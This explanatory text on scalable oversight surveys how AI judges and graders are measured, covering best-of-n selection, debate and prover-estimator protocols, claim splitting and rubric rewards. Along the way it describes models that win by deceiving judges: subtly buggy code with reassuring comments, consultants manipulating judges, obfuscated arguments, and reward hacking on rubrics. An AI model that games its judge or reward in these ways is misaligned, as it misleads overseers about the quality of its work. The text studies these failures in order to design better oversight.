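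The loss alone doesn't show how hard the choice was. Landesberg therefore measures the judge's gain over a random choice as a fraction of the largest possible gain. Similarly, debate researchers measure what fraction of the gap between blind and informed judges a protocol closes.

A random choice among the three median functions is worth 0.57 on average. Ana's choice is worth 0.6, so she recovers only 10% of the possible gain, while Ben recovers all of it.

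Ordinary measures of agreement can overstate how well a judge chooses among answers. In Landesberg's test on 5,000 chatbot prompts, GPT-5's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference grades, which many developers would consider acceptable. Yet when it chose among four answers, it recovered only 21% of the possible gain. Most of the variation in the grades was between prompts, since some prompts get poor answers from every model. A judge that recognizes those prompts will agree with the reference overall, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was only 0.27.

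A judge can rank outputs correctly and still get the size of an improvement wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) compared a model judge with one person on 20 pairs of code samples, each showing the same code before and after an AI system made it more readable. The judge and the person ranked the samples similarly, but the gap between the two versions was 2.8 times larger in the judge's grades. Because there was only one human rater, the comparison can't show which of them was wrong.

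All these measures also depend on where the reference grades come from. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on plans that specified which software tools to use and in what order. A program calculated the reference grades by comparing each plan with a correct one. QwQ-32B came closest to the program's grades when the judges could see the correct plan, but GPT-OSS-120B came closest to human graders in a separate comparison.

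### The agent score difference

Scoring the judge may be the wrong aim if the purpose of oversight is to train honest models. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who always believes the model's chosen answer can be highly accurate without providing any oversight.

They propose measuring what the model, or agent, gains by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. The *agent score difference* is:

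ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the agent argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the agent argues for that. They come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If p_true is 0.8 and p_false is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. If the judge believes everything the agent argues, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

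The judge in the first example believes the agent in both runs, so its accuracy would be 50%. The score difference is positive, so the agent still does better by telling the truth. Roger's case for open consultancy also depends on this condition.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues demonstrated the measure on 100 school maths questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the agents were stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The researchers replaced the logarithms with the *Brier score*, which is based on squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. The formula then simplifies to twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

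| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.366 to 1.423 |
| Judge alone | 1.235 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.229 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.283 to 0.367 |

Debate gave agents the strongest incentive to be truthful, but it was only slightly stronger than the incentive from a judge who heard no arguments and rewarded agents for agreeing with it. Consultancy did far worse than either. The researchers suggest that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. Their instructions to consultants, but not to debaters, also said that arguments didn't have to be correct, which may have contributed.

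The experiment was small and relied on models asked to imitate honest and dishonest agents. An average can hide rare cases in which lying is highly rewarded, so Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst results as well.

They point out that the measure could be extended to graded work by replacing "true" and "false" with quality ratings. Of the three median functions, Ana would reward an agent most for submitting the one that rearranges the list, so training on her grades would encourage that flaw. Ben would reward it most for submitting the best function. But an experimenter still has to know the quality of each output to calculate the measure.

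### Testing graders against physicians

The most common solution for open-ended work is to split answer quality into yes-or-no criteria and test the grader on each one. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, did this for answers to health questions. Its test of graders used 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a given criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, agreeing with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

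The physicians marked 77.0% of the criteria as met, the same proportion as in the macro-F1 table above. A grader that always answered "met" would therefore have been 77% accurate, with a macro-F1 of 0.44.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, which limits how well any grader can do. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information or ambiguous wording in the health question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although most of it remained unexplained.

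Physicians also agree less about some models' answers than about others'. Zheng and colleagues compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 criterion verdicts, and the macro-F1 between the groups ranged from 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's answers to 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's. Agreement was often low when an answer was broadly plausible but left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care.

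GPT-5.1 averaged 0.759 against the two groups on the same verdicts. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.777, and training it on physicians' verdicts raised its score to 0.826. GPT-5.1's strictness probably explains part of its low score.

In *JHealthBench-L* (November 2026), Hisada, Orimo and colleagues tested newer graders on a version of HealthBench adapted for Japan. Two physicians judged each criterion, and the researchers settled disagreements to produce 997 reference verdicts. They scored graders by macro-F1 and by the average error in each answer's overall score, which weights the criteria by importance.

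| Grader | Macro-F1 | Average error in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 | 0.144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 | 0.187 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.846 | 0.184 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 | 0.261 |
| One physician against the other | 0.756 | 0.235 |

Qwen and Opus are nearly tied on macro-F1, but Opus's error in the overall score is 30% larger. Two graders can differ in this way even if they make equally many mistakes on single criteria, because mistakes partly cancel out when some are too strict and others too lenient, but add up when they all go in the same direction. All the graders were stricter than the reference on average, and Qwen was the least strict. GPT-6.1-Sol, the strictest, did better on macro-F1 than the two physicians did when compared with each other, but worse on the overall score.

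The last row makes the graders look better than they are because it compares physicians with one another, not with the settled verdicts. Against the settled verdicts, the two sets of physicians' verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898, higher than any grader, though they had helped determine the settled verdicts. On cases that overlapped with the original HealthBench test, Hisada and colleagues found that graders scored 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

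*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes a fairer comparison. Three physicians judge every criterion, and the researchers test each physician against the other two. If those two disagree, a fourth physician decides. But the researchers accept a grader if it does at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians, so a grader that agrees less well than most physicians can still pass.

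Where experts reasonably disagree, a single reference verdict can lead an experimenter to choose the wrong grader. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. Under the usual method, each human rater must choose "yes" or "no", even if both seem reasonable, and experimenters pick the model that agrees most with those choices. The model picked this way performed 34% worse than the one Guerdan and colleagues picked after allowing for raters who would have accepted both answers.

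A grader with high agreement on the criteria can still fail to respond to a particular mistake. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) took HealthBench answers, had a model insert errors into them, and asked three strong graders to score both versions. All three agreed on which version scored higher, or that the two tied, in only 37.7% of pairs. Each grader's most common result was a tie.

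## Choosing among outputs the model has written

A judge searching a 900-line program for flaws usually has no correct version to compare it to. But the model that wrote the program can write as many other versions as the experimenter wants, and the judge can choose among them. This restores some of the convenience of fixed options, though there is no guarantee that any version is correct.

### Best-of-n and tournaments

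In *best-of-n*, the model writes n outputs for the same task, the judge grades each one separately, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest grade. Khan and colleagues used this method to find persuasive arguments for an answer they had set in advance. In open-ended work, experimenters use it to choose the answer.

In a *pairwise tournament*, the judge compares outputs two at a time, so it doesn't need a consistent grading scale. A knockout discards the loser of each pair until one output is left, which takes n − 1 comparisons for n outputs. A round robin compares every pair and keeps the output with the most wins, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. For 16 outputs, a knockout takes 15 comparisons and a round robin takes 120. Both numbers double if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias.

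Knockouts need few comparisons, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best output. Suppose one of four programs is correct, and the judge prefers it to a wrong one 76% of the time, like the earlier judge with a d′ of 1. The correct program has to win twice, which happens 58% of the time if the judge's errors are independent. In a round robin, it can lose once and still tie for first. But a round robin may have no clear winner, because a judge could prefer A to B for its speed, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its error messages.

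Either method produces a winner even when every output is wrong, so the judge still needs a threshold to decide whether the winner is good enough to use.

### How good the best output can be

Suppose each output is right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n outputs is right follows the same formula as the chance of a false alarm in a long report:

1 − (1 − p)^n

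No judge can do better than this by choosing. With p = 0.2 and n = 4, even a perfect judge gets a right answer only 59% of the time. The table compares that limit with the results for a judge with a d′ of 1 who picks the output that makes the best impression.

| Outputs to choose from | Perfect judge (%) | Judge with d′ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 59 | 38 |
| 10 | 89 | 50 |
| 20 | 99 | 58 |

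The ceiling severely limits both judges when there are only four outputs. With 20, at least one output is almost always right, but the imperfect judge has trouble identifying it.

A model tends to repeat its mistakes, which limits how much choosing among its outputs can help. For example, all four versions of the median function may call `values.sort()`, which reorders the caller's list, and choosing among them won't remove the flaw.

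Suppose the model is right 40% of the time on half the tasks and never right on the other half. Its average is still 20%, but the ceiling with four outputs falls from 59% to 44%, and no number of outputs can raise it above 50%. An experimenter can vary the instructions or background material to make the outputs less alike, but this helps only if some of the variations lead the model to a right answer.

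### When selection rewards pleasing the judge

In the table above, more outputs always help, because the answers the judge likes best are mostly right. This stops being true if the model occasionally writes a wrong answer that the judge likes better than any right one.

Suppose 20% of a model's programs are correct, and the judge scores them 0.9. Another 79% have errors the judge detects, and score 0.3. The last 1% have a subtle bug with a reassuring comment beside it, and score 0.99. When the highest-scoring of n programs is chosen, it is correct only if the n programs include a correct one and none with the subtle bug, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.79^n.

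| Programs to choose from | Chosen program is right (%) | Judge's average score for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.67 |
| 14 | 83 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 37 | 0.96 |

As the sample grows to 14 programs, the judge's score and the true success rate both rise. Beyond 14, the score keeps rising but the success rate falls, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a deceptive program. This is *over-optimisation*, often called Goodharting after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. An experimenter who looked only at the judge's scores would think sampling 100 programs was better than sampling 14.

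A two-option test would barely reveal this weakness. If the experimenter paired each right program with a random wrong program from the model, this judge would choose correctly 99% of the time, since only one wrong program in 80 is deceptive. But selecting from 100 programs yields a deceptive one 63% of the time. Training against the judge could be even worse, because the model could learn to write deceptive programs every time.

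### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether debate protects against over-optimisation. The team worried that training on questions that are hard to check would make models more convincing faster than it made them more accurate. They used best-of-n as a low-compute substitute for training.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote solutions to competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, theorem proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model. It judged whether each solution was correct by answering "yes" or "no", and the solution's score was the probability it gave to "yes".

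The team compared three protocols. The judge saw only the solution in the first, the solution and a critique in the second, and the solution, a critique and a rebuttal in the third. The instructions forbade the critic to concede that a solution was right and the defender to concede that it was wrong. Their positions were therefore assigned, whereas the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could agree with the proposer.

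The experiments measured how often the selected solution was correct, not how often the judge's verdicts were correct. These rates can differ because an overly lenient judge can still rank solutions well.

For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question. From this pool, the team could calculate the effect of any amount of selection without generating more text. If they rank N solutions by score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, and draw n of them with replacement, the chance that the solution with rank r is the best one drawn is:

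(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below r. With 50 solutions, the best has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10.

Selection with a critic works from the inside out. For each solution, the team first selected critiques that lowered the judge's score and calculated the average score the solution would get against them. Then they selected solutions by those adjusted scores. Here is a made-up example with two solutions and two critiques of each:

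| Judge's score | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Without a critique | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| After the first critique | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After the second critique | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Without critiques, A wins. With a critique picked at random, B wins, averaging 0.55 to A's 0.5. With the most damaging critique of each, B still wins, by 0.5 to 0.2. In this example, adding critiques changes the choice, but selecting the strongest ones doesn't change it again.

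On the programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone, without a critic, raised the judge's approval but made the chosen solutions less accurate. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points, so this level of selection doesn't always cause over-optimisation. Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on the programming and Lean problems. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean problems.

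Selecting stronger critiques or rebuttals made no measurable difference overall, but it could still have a small benefit. As selection becomes stronger, the result depends on fewer of the sampled critiques, so the estimates become too noisy to detect a small effect. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics might matter only on harder questions, or after much more selection of solutions.

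A follow-up comment on the study compares two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot. Picking the most damaging critiques added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from steadier scores rather than from competition between increasingly strong opponents.

The team checked whether debate helped only because it used more text. They gave Sonnet extra room to think before writing its solution, up to the length of the longest critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more.

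Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. In one of these questions, a walker starts at the centre of a tree and moves at random, painting each point it visits. The program has to calculate the average number of steps until every point is painted. Sonnet's program used a formula that Sonnet had checked only against the sample answer.

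For a tree with two branches of one step each, that formula gives 6, but the true average is 5. The walker paints the first endpoint in one step. It then reaches an endpoint every two steps, with an even chance that it is the unpainted one, so painting the second takes four more steps on average. The answer in one critique was also 6, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The answer in a stronger critique was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

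The formula fails on this tree, so the judge was right to reject the program. But both critiques got the arithmetic wrong, and the stronger one was more effective partly because its mistake differed from the program's. Selecting critiques for their effect on the judge doesn't ensure they are correct.

The main analysis covers only 28 questions, chosen because Sonnet solved them on some attempts but no more than 60%. The broad pattern also held on another 30 questions chosen with a looser filter, and with several other debaters and judges. Letting the Qwen judge reason before deciding on programming problems improved the results of selection against it alone, but didn't change the team's conclusions about critics.

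Sonnet had no hidden space for reasoning during the debates. A critic would sometimes raise several false objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge might no longer believe the critic. Best-of-n also treats each question separately, whereas a model in training could learn a trick that fools the judge on many questions.

All the tasks had checkable answers, so the team could see accuracy fall while approval rose. On an essay or a plan, they would have seen only the rise in approval. They started with checkable tasks because they think debate training that fails there would almost certainly fail on tasks that are hard to check. But success on checkable tasks doesn't show that the training would also succeed on hard-to-check ones.

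### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judges on a fuzzy task. Each question shows two AI safety research proposals, and the judge has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Each question has a fixed answer, but that answer is an expert's opinion, and the rejected proposal isn't necessarily wrong.

Baig and colleagues also used best-of-n in producing the proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 80 for each research question, with different summaries of earlier papers in its instructions to make the proposals more varied. After several rounds of selection, mostly by Opus 4.6, the researchers kept 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Such selection probably makes the final choice harder, because it discards the proposals that are easiest to reject.

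Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them assessed each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, the preferences of researchers in different pairs agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% on judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, but did not clearly improve on the others.

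The recorded discussions suggest why experts disagree about such proposals. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the text, which discussion can easily correct. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work on new cases. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, or disagreed about how well a proposal met those criteria.

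Baig and colleagues wanted labels that other experts would mostly share, so they kept only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

Baig and colleagues estimated human performance at 77% by checking these labels against scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion. This estimate often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another's for the second, which adds noise if one of them marks more generously. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement.

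The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because there were so few pairs. A score of 60% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, and 77% to about 1.0, by the earlier formula for two-way choices.

Seeing the proposals together gave Fable little advantage. When it scored them one at a time, to two decimal places, the scores implied the right preference 58% of the time. More reasoning made a bigger difference. At its lowest effort setting, Fable was right 48% of the time in direct comparisons and 46% with separate scores. No other model tested this way improved with more reasoning in both formats.

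Elimination doesn't help much with such a choice, because even if there is a good objection to one research proposal, the other may have a worse problem. The judge has to weigh a more important question against a more practical plan, for example, and predict what experiments would find. Long proposals are also harder to compare, because the judge has to find the differences that matter across two whole documents.

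The models also relied on things the researchers had tried to exclude. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that prompted it, even though both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

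Those 18 pairs are the closest to best-of-n, where every output answers the same question. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions and 60% of all pairs. If both figures come from the same set of runs, Fable was right on only about a quarter of the 18. The sample is tiny, but the result fits Landesberg's finding that judges can look better across many prompts than when they choose among answers to one prompt.

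In the comments on *TASTE*, one reader pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgements, and that before discussion they did little better than chance. A member of the study's team replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader estimated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that Fable used little text and had no web search, so both the people and the model may have performed below their best.

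Models do much better when an experiment's results can replace the judge. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems, each with a measurable score, and had them design a series of experiments that a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than the models in Baig and colleagues' test, matched the best human attempts using less than half as much compute for experiments. The two tests measure different skills, since Sherburn supplied the research problems and the models could learn from each result before planning the next experiment, while a judge choosing between two unperformed proposals has no results to learn from.

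## Splitting an output into yes-or-no claims

Best-of-n gives the judge several outputs to choose from. An experimenter can instead keep a single output and replace "how good is this?" with yes-or-no questions about it. Each question has two fixed options, so two debaters can take opposite sides.

Take the first median function, which rearranges the caller's list and crashes when the list is empty. Suppose the model that wrote it added a note: "Returns the median of a non-empty list. If the number of values is even, averages the middle two." The experimenter could put this output to the judge in three forms:

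| Form | Claims the judge has to accept or reject | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One overall claim | The function has no serious flaw | No, if either flaw counts as serious |
| Claims taken from the note | It returns the median of a non-empty list; it averages the middle two values when necessary | Yes, yes |
| Rubric | It returns the right median; it leaves the caller's list unchanged; it raises a `ValueError` for an empty list | Yes, no, no |

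With the overall claim, the judge has to search for flaws. The claims in the note are easy to check, but neither mentions a flaw. The rubric exposes both flaws because whoever wrote it had already thought of them.

### Why debate theory uses yes-or-no questions

Irving and colleagues based their theory of debate on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems, mostly yes-or-no ones, by how hard they are to solve. They model the human judge as a fast procedure that reads a statement and returns true or false. Yes-or-no claims also suit debate because one debater can defend a claim and the other its denial.

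They proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an extremely long time. The debaters do this by narrowing their dispute until only one small step is left.

Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the true figure, 41,538, her total implies 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to that half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's additions and whether that number is prime.

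The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many places in a transcript the judge has to look at. For problems in a slightly extended version of PSPACE, that number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar narrowing of a dispute over a large change to a program. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

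To split a free-form output into yes-or-no claims, someone has to state a main claim that is definitely true or false. "The output has no serious flaw" isn't such a claim until they decide what counts as serious. The main claim has to break down into smaller claims that settle it by a rule everyone accepts in advance, and the judge has to judge the smallest claims correctly. For an output as long as a 100-page report, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters reveal only the parts they are arguing about, which works only if they can't fake those parts.

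Mistakes by the judge may be especially harmful in training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who learn only from the judge's true-or-false verdicts. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but a number proportional to d × k if k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run. The debate result is a worst case, so the effect may be smaller on typical problems.

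### When nobody can find the false step

In the argument about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the error, but if the numbers had 300 digits, he couldn't count the primes in either half. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, so that both debaters know there is an error somewhere but neither can find it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose without prompting in early experiments with human debaters.

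In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, *prover-estimator debate*, Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. If neither of them can tell where the error is, Alice can't show that any of Bob's doubts are unreasonable, and she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can make these estimates with not much more computing power than Alice.

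However, some correct arguments also lose. Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 100 claims all being true, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If his doubts are independent, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true, and Alice may be unable to show that 99% is too low for any one claim. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition of stability because an error in the original had affected their main theorem.

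Their guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on her strategy. Li, Xun and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol that works on every question in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of the smaller claims at random to examine further.

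Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking one at random. If Alice says that only 50 do, a single bad paper could overturn the claim, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is about 4 when Alice names 66 papers. Bob's chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ. If each paper's soundness depends on smaller claims of the same kind, and so on for d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that is one in 64, so 200 repetitions would catch a lie about 96% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, nearly a million.

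Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol breaks claims down in this way and can learn about human judgement only by asking questions, it cannot work with substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgements.

The theory is less encouraging for a claim like "this 900-line program has no serious flaw", because one bad line can make it false. When n claims must all be true, ρ equals n, and random checks are unlikely to find a lone error. The author would need overlapping evidence instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest tests that together show the code probably works, even if Bob doubts each one.

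### True claims that mislead

Fact-checking systems often split a text into claims and check each one. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that every claim should follow from the text, and that together the claims should cover everything in the text that can be verified. The claims from the note about the median function meet both conditions, but none of them states that the function rearranges the list, because that isn't in the note.

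It is also unclear how finely to split a text. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but the claim about California also implies "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". If the score is the share of claims that are true, splitting the true claims more finely raises the score without changing the text.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. Even when splitting does preserve truth, it can lose what a reader would infer from the whole claim. The survey reports better results for arithmetic. One system that checks financial claims against companies' filings accepted none of 600 false claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

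Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested whether checkers notice a misleading order of events. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and then goes out with John. The misleading version includes only events that happened, but it puts the outing first, so the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

The researchers made such versions of 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes and measured how well checkers could tell them from accurate summaries, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, scored 50.5% when it checked the facts one by one and 64.2% when it read the whole summary. A stronger model would probably do better with the whole summary, but it still couldn't find a false statement by checking the facts one by one, because they are all true. Adding a check on the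 order of events helped, but only because the researchers already knew what was missing.

### Rubrics as a training reward

A rubric can include items that the output doesn't mention. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small model on medical and science questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. Its rubric gives five points for using the right formula, five for recommending about 150 units over the first four hours, and four for explaining why doctors correct the problem only partly at first. A model wrote each rubric from a reference answer.

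In the simplest version, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The choice of weights can decide which output scores higher. Suppose a median function gets five points for the right result, three for leaving the list unchanged and two for handling an empty list. A function that returns the right result and handles an empty list but rearranges the list scores 0.7. One that returns the right result and leaves the list unchanged but fails on an empty list scores 0.8. Swapping the last two weights reverses the order. A function that never sorts the list is useless, but it could still score 0.5 by meeting the other two criteria.

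In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on part of HealthBench, the set of health questions with criteria written by physicians, and tested them on another part:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Overall grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Overall grade, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
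| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Rubrics helped, especially when their author had a good answer to work from. But in all three rubric rows, the judge read the criteria and then gave one overall grade. In the main comparison, this worked better than adding up weighted yes-or-no verdicts.

Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge model, GPT-4o-mini, for the training rewards and for the scores in their main HealthBench comparison, so some of the gain there may come from fitting that judge's scoring. Their results on multiple-choice science questions don't have this problem, and there rubric training scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on overall grades.

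In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this by having three stronger models check the training judge's verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, or for a point the answer never stated.

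Using a better judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

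Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking for errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Their evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and models rather than people judged overall quality. HealthBench's own criteria also mostly reward inclusion, with 76.1% of the weight, so a higher HealthBench score may partly reflect the same problem.

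Researchers have since tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria in response to the model's errors, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Leaving out criteria can't penalise a flaw that no criterion mentions, so a person or a model still has to identify what is missing.

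### The same rule, alone and in a list

A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on the other criteria it is given. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (November 2026) tested six judge models on 500 conversations, using 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's published specification for its models' behaviour. The judges assessed each rule in a separate request, then all 57 in one request.

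In one conversation, an AI model tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this broke a rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violations when given all 57 rules.

Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change of this kind, almost always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes were on matters of style, such as being concise. But all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a safety rule that forbids a model from pursuing objectives it was not given.

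Liao and colleagues also compared the verdict on the whole set of rules with the one implied by checking each rule separately, where a single violation fails the response. The two verdicts differed in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase could come from false alarms, which accumulate over separate checks as they do over the claims in a long report. False alarms can't explain why judges became more lenient about the same rule, but they do mean that the separate verdicts aren't necessarily right.

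There was no answer key to settle this. In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, a model urges a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B said the response encouraged illegal behaviour when it saw only the rule about illegal behaviour, but said it encouraged safe behaviour when it saw the full set of rules. Lawyers also read a rule in the light of those around it, but they have explicit principles for doing so, whereas the judge model's change of interpretation is easy to miss.

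Telling the judges to give a verdict on every rule before the overall one made three of them more consistent and two less. Training one judge to make its overall verdict match its separate ones cut its rate of disagreement from 70.9% to 37.5%. Rewriting the rules with explicit priorities and exemptions also improved consistency, though a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Parts that remain fuzzy

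Some questions still require judgement after they are split up. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers how researchers might use AI to decide whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Part of that decision is judging how much evidence an experiment on a different model, deliberately trained to misbehave, provides about the new one. Experts could disagree about this even if they accepted every result of the experiment.

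Bowkis and colleagues reply that splitting is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research. For the median function, "leaves the caller's list unchanged" is much easier to judge than "fit for use", but "easy to maintain" may not be.

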